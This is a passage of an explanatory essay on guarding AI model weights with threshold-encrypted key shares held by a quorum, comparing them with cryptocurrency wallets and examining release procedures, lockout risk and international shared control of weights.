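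Saving a checkpoint needs no approval. Anyone can send coins to a cold wallet, because only spending them requires the private key. Similarly, training machines can encrypt each checkpoint's data key with a public key whose private half exists only as shares. The machines can then add to the archive but cannot decrypt anything in it.

A quorum protects little if unencrypted copies of the weights remain elsewhere. Training outside protected hardware leaves such copies on the company's own disks, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying them once the company has encrypted the model for use. Their stricter option is to train inside an enclave, so that even the company never has direct access to the weights.

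An archived checkpoint is the closest thing an AI company has to a cold wallet. Nobody is waiting for it, so the holders can take a day to check a request. But a cold wallet can sign a transfer without revealing its key, whereas opening a checkpoint puts all the weights in a machine's memory. From then on they are as exposed as those of any model in use. The company should re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key before returning it to the archive, in case the old key leaked.

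A quorum can also guard weights moving between sites, at least under the draft SL5 standard. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, so large transfers travel on encrypted drives. The quorum's members can withhold the decryption key until the receiving site reports that the drive has arrived with its seals intact, so a courier who copies it on the way gets only an encrypted file. This works for occasional deliveries. But if three sites trained a model together and each sent a drive to the other two every day, there would be 2,190 deliveries a year, and software would have to release most of the keys.

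A live quorum is probably best used to approve the release of weights to the machines that serve customers, because these releases are rare and have large consequences. A big service may use thousands of machines in several clouds, so the holders would approve a list of chips and a program instead of each machine. They could use a different key for each cloud, but a break-in at any one cloud would still expose the same weights.

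A quorum cannot approve every query once the model is in service. If three people each spent ten seconds on every one of the imagined service's 86 million daily queries, the company would need about 90,000 approvers working eight-hour days. Approving queries also would not stop an intruder from copying the weights out of memory.

Shared approval is more realistic for a short, sensitive test, such as the trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. However, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that the trial used a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions in place of real secrets.

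A quorum is harder to apply to researchers. Shah and colleagues explain that many teams work on collecting data and training a large model, so many people end up with access to the weights. A dedicated team at Google DeepMind monitors who has access and how they use it, partly to find access it can remove. Researchers who only need the model's answers don't need access to the weights. For the rest, a quorum could approve an experiment's code and let it run without giving the researcher the key. If the experiment trains the model further, it produces a new version about as sensitive as the original, so the approval has to cover where that version goes.

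When a company retires a model, the weights go back into cold storage, sometimes for decades. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting a retired model would remove one target for thieves, but a company that has promised to keep it needs a quorum that will still work after its original members have left.

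### A 30-day release

The illustrative design below combines parts of published systems, and there seems to be no public example of an AI company using all of it. In this example, a company wants to run an archived two-terabyte checkpoint on four servers for 30 days. Five people from different teams hold shares, and any three can approve the release.

1. An engineer submits a request that names the checkpoint, the chips in the four servers, the hash of the program and the expiry date.
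2. Each server starts an enclave, which sends the holders an attestation and a one-time public key.
3. The holders check the request on their own devices. Three of them use their shares to compute partial results from the checkpoint's wrapped data key, and encrypt these results for the enclaves.
4. Each enclave combines the partial results into the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
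5. After 30 days, the enclaves erase the key and the weights unless the holders have approved a new release.

In the simplest form of quorum-released decryption, the machine rebuilds the holders' shared key and could use it to unlock every other checkpoint that depends on it. Step 3 avoids this in much the same way as threshold signing. Take the earlier shared key, 7, with its public key, 13, in arithmetic modulo 23. To wrap the data key 6, the company picks a random number, say 3, and stores two values:

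- 2³ = 8
- 6 × 13³, which is 6 × 12 = 72, or 3 modulo 23

The holders can use the 8 to recover the 12, which hides the data key. Holders 1 and 2 each multiply their share by their Lagrange coefficient, and both get 20, or 9 modulo 11. Each then raises 8 to the ninth power, which is 9 modulo 23, and sends the result to the enclave. The enclave multiplies the two 9s to get 81, or 12 modulo 23. It then divides the stored 3 by 12 to get 6, because 6 × 12 is 3 modulo 23. The enclave now has this checkpoint's data key but cannot unlock any other checkpoint.

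The table tests the design against the four kinds of quorum failure seen in cryptocurrency, and then against an intrusion after the release.

| What goes wrong | What the design stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The holders see a false request | A web page that shows one program and submits another | A harmful program that reviewers have approved, or a forged attestation |
| An intruder controls the system that sends requests | Release to a machine outside the approved list | Anything that software may do without asking people |
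| One break-in reaches several holders | The capture of one or two holders | The capture of three through a shared weakness |
| The decryption software leaks shares | A slow leak, if the holders refresh their shares every month | A flaw that reveals a share in one release |
| An intruder enters a server after release | Reading the memory from outside the enclave | Copying by someone who defeats the enclave |

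The second row depends on what happens when a server breaks. If software can approve any replacement, an intruder can present their own machine as the replacement and the software will approve it, just as Binance's signing service signed the thieves' withdrawal. The automatic rule should accept only spare chips that the holders have already listed and that run the same program.

Quorum holders also need separate means of access. BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that Binance first thought its attackers had got in through a compromised laptop, but then found "additional points of breach". An attacker with several entry points may have time to reach a third holder.

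The design resists leaky software better than a hot wallet does because the holders rarely use their shares. BitForge needed sixteen signatures in the worst case, which a busy hot wallet soon produces. Sixteen monthly releases would take more than a year, and the holders would have refreshed their shares many times by then. A flaw that needed only one session, like some of those in TSSHOCK, would still defeat the design.

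The quorum helps least in the fifth row. Suppose an intruder defeats an enclave on day 12, 18 days before the release expires. Under an egress limit of 10 MB/s, the intruder can copy the full model in 2.3 days. Under a limit of 1 MB/s, the intruder can copy about 78% of it before the release expires. A two-day release would reduce that to less than 9%, but the holders would have to approve a release every other day. Each renewal would also need freshly started machines, because an intruder still on the old ones could keep copying. The enclaves also need a trustworthy clock, or an intruder could keep the release open by giving them the wrong date.

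### Losing the key

A quorum can also lock out the rightful owner. The standard warning about this is QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange, although the Ontario Securities Commission concluded in 2020 that most of the losses there came from fraud by its founder, Gerald Cotten. After Cotten died in December 2018, the company said that only he could open the cold wallets, which supposedly held most of its customers' coins. Investigators found that the wallets had been almost empty for months. About 103 bitcoin did get stuck when the exchange sent them to those wallets by mistake after his death, but they were moved in December 2022, so somebody apparently had the keys.

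QuadrigaCX is therefore a better example of a company that nobody had checked than of a lost key. An AI company can check whether the holders' shares of its archive key still work, without opening a model, by having them open a small test file encrypted with the same key.

Regular tests matter most for retired models. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance per year of losing their share, perhaps by leaving the company or breaking a device. If nobody replaces lost shares, the chance that fewer than three remain after ten years is about 77%. If the company checks once a year and replaces what is missing, the chance of losing the key within the decade falls to about 8%. Checking every three months reduces it to about 0.7%. Any three remaining holders can create a replacement share, so the company only has to notice losses while at least three shares remain.

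A quorum may have all its keys and still be unable to use them. In November 2017, multisignature wallets made by Parity, an Ethereum software company, depended on one shared program. A user took ownership of that program and deleted it, apparently by accident. About 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million, became stuck in 587 wallets. Their owners still had valid keys, but the program that acted on their signatures was gone. A proposal to restore it failed because it would have required changing Ethereum itself.

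Weights could become inaccessible in a similar way if their key existed only inside an enclave, as RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves lack permanent storage, and that such an enclave could hold the key in its encrypted memory if it never shut down. A power cut would then destroy the key. The company could run several such enclaves at different sites, but each would be another place to steal the key from.

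An AI company can recover from a lockout more easily than a cryptocurrency custodian can. It can store encrypted copies of the weights at several sites and, if it loses the key to all of them, train another model. Retraining is expensive and would not produce an identical model, which matters if the company has promised to preserve a particular one. But nobody can recover a bitcoin whose key is lost. This difference should affect the choice of threshold. The figures below assume that each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a separate 5% chance of being stolen.

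| Shares needed | Chance that the company locks itself out | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

For a custodian, losing a key can be as bad as having it stolen, so 3-of-5 is a natural compromise. An AI company with a dangerous model might prefer 4-of-5. If retraining costs $300 million, a 2.3% risk of having to retrain costs about $7 million on average. That may be worth paying to make theft of the key about forty times less likely than under 3-of-5. The calculation assumes the holders share no weakness.

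### The pressure to leave a key on a server

A quorum is practical for access to archived models, but not for every restart of a large training run, because restarts are too frequent. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled almost all of them. Waiting half an hour for a quorum before each restart would have added nearly nine days and, at $2 per GPU per hour, cost about $7 million in idle GPU time.

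If staff are repeatedly called at night to approve restarts, somebody will suggest storing enough shares on a server that can approve them automatically. Whoever controlled that server could then open the checkpoint without anyone else's approval. Keeping the key service cold, meaning disconnected until it is needed, doesn't guarantee human approval either, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the connection to be automatic. An automatic connection reduces the time during which an attacker can reach the service, but no person checks the request.

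In a better arrangement, when one server fails, the others can pass the key from their enclaves to a listed spare that runs the same program. The holders are needed only if every machine loses the key at once or the company wants to use new hardware or new code. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, so a company might need to call on the holders about as often.

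The drawback is that the running machines together behave like a hot wallet. An intruder who gets a machine onto the list of spares can cause a crash and wait for the key to arrive, so the full quorum must approve the list.

### Holders outside the company

All five holders in the illustration answer to the same management. Giving shares to a government, an auditor or several states would limit management's power over releases, but only if the number of shares outsiders hold and the number required for a release are set correctly.

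| Who holds the shares | Can the company open the model alone? | Can the outsiders block it? | Can the outsiders open it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, one outsider | Yes | No | No |
| 4-of-5, two outsiders | No | Yes, if both refuse | No |
| 3-of-5, three outsiders | No | Yes, if all three refuse | Yes, if they have the encrypted weights |

In the first arrangement, the outsider adds some independence but has no veto. The other two give outsiders real power, but only if the company has not kept a readable copy of the weights from training. If it has, it can ignore them. Outside control therefore has to begin during training.

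Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to states jointly building AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to decryption. Every founding state's leader would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. One purpose is to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished and includes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

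Under a 6-of-9 rule, any four states can block a release, and the United States cannot open the model alone. But six other states could open it without the United States. That conflicts with the project's voting rules, under which releasing weights takes two-thirds of the votes and the United States has 52%. To make the cryptography match the treaty, the founders would have to require the American key share, which would also let the United States keep the model locked.

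The shares protect the weights much less once the project is running the model. Half the computing power would be in the United States, in machines holding readable weights. If the US government seized those buildings, it would have a copy that the other eight states could not take back by refusing future releases. The kill switches might help, but only if they erased the weights before anyone copied them. If any one state can use them, they also create a new risk that a state will shut down the project during a dispute. If each state independently has a 3% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one of the nine does it in a given year is about 24%.

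Splitting the key avoids a problem with splitting the model itself. Secret shares of the key reveal nothing until six states combine them, but a missing piece of the model might be replaceable through training. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how much training this takes in image classifiers and game-playing agents. The difficulty depended less on the number of missing weights than on their type and position in the model. A state with eight of nine pieces might therefore be able to rebuild the ninth with fairly little training.

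Outsiders would keep more control if every use of the model needed their agreement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance, and discusses splitting every weight with multi-party computation or encrypting the model under all the parties' keys. It puts the slowdown at about a hundredfold, but the newer language-model experiments discussed earlier suggest roughly a thousandfold for multi-party computation.

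An enclave that runs only programs approved by every party is much faster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest this for states that want to test each other's models, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. They also suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the centre closely. The monitoring would give other states some evidence about what happens after a release, which their key shares cannot provide.

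Outside holders lose most of their influence after the first release if releases never expire, but if releases do expire, any four of the nine states can shut down the model by not renewing the release. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines the same dilemma for rules built into AI chips. In its basic scheme, all the major states or blocs must sign each new set of rules, which expires after perhaps three months, and chips without valid rules lock down. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Similarly, a state that had already stolen a model would lose little by blocking its release to the others.

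Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules unchanged. By inference, the same approach for weights might require six of the nine states to approve a new model or program, but only five to renew a release that was already running. However, after all nine had agreed on a safer program, five might secretly renew the old one for their own machines. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state's signing device could number its approvals and refuse to sign two that conflict, but they leave the details to further research.

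Aarne and Petrie also point out that some people might want the deadlock. If AI development could endanger everyone, there is a case for stopping it whenever a major power withdraws its consent. That argument is easier to accept for research than for a model that hospitals already use, so they suggest limiting the veto to research chips if those can be told apart from chips running deployed models. Weights are harder to separate this way because a company may use the same model for research and deployment.
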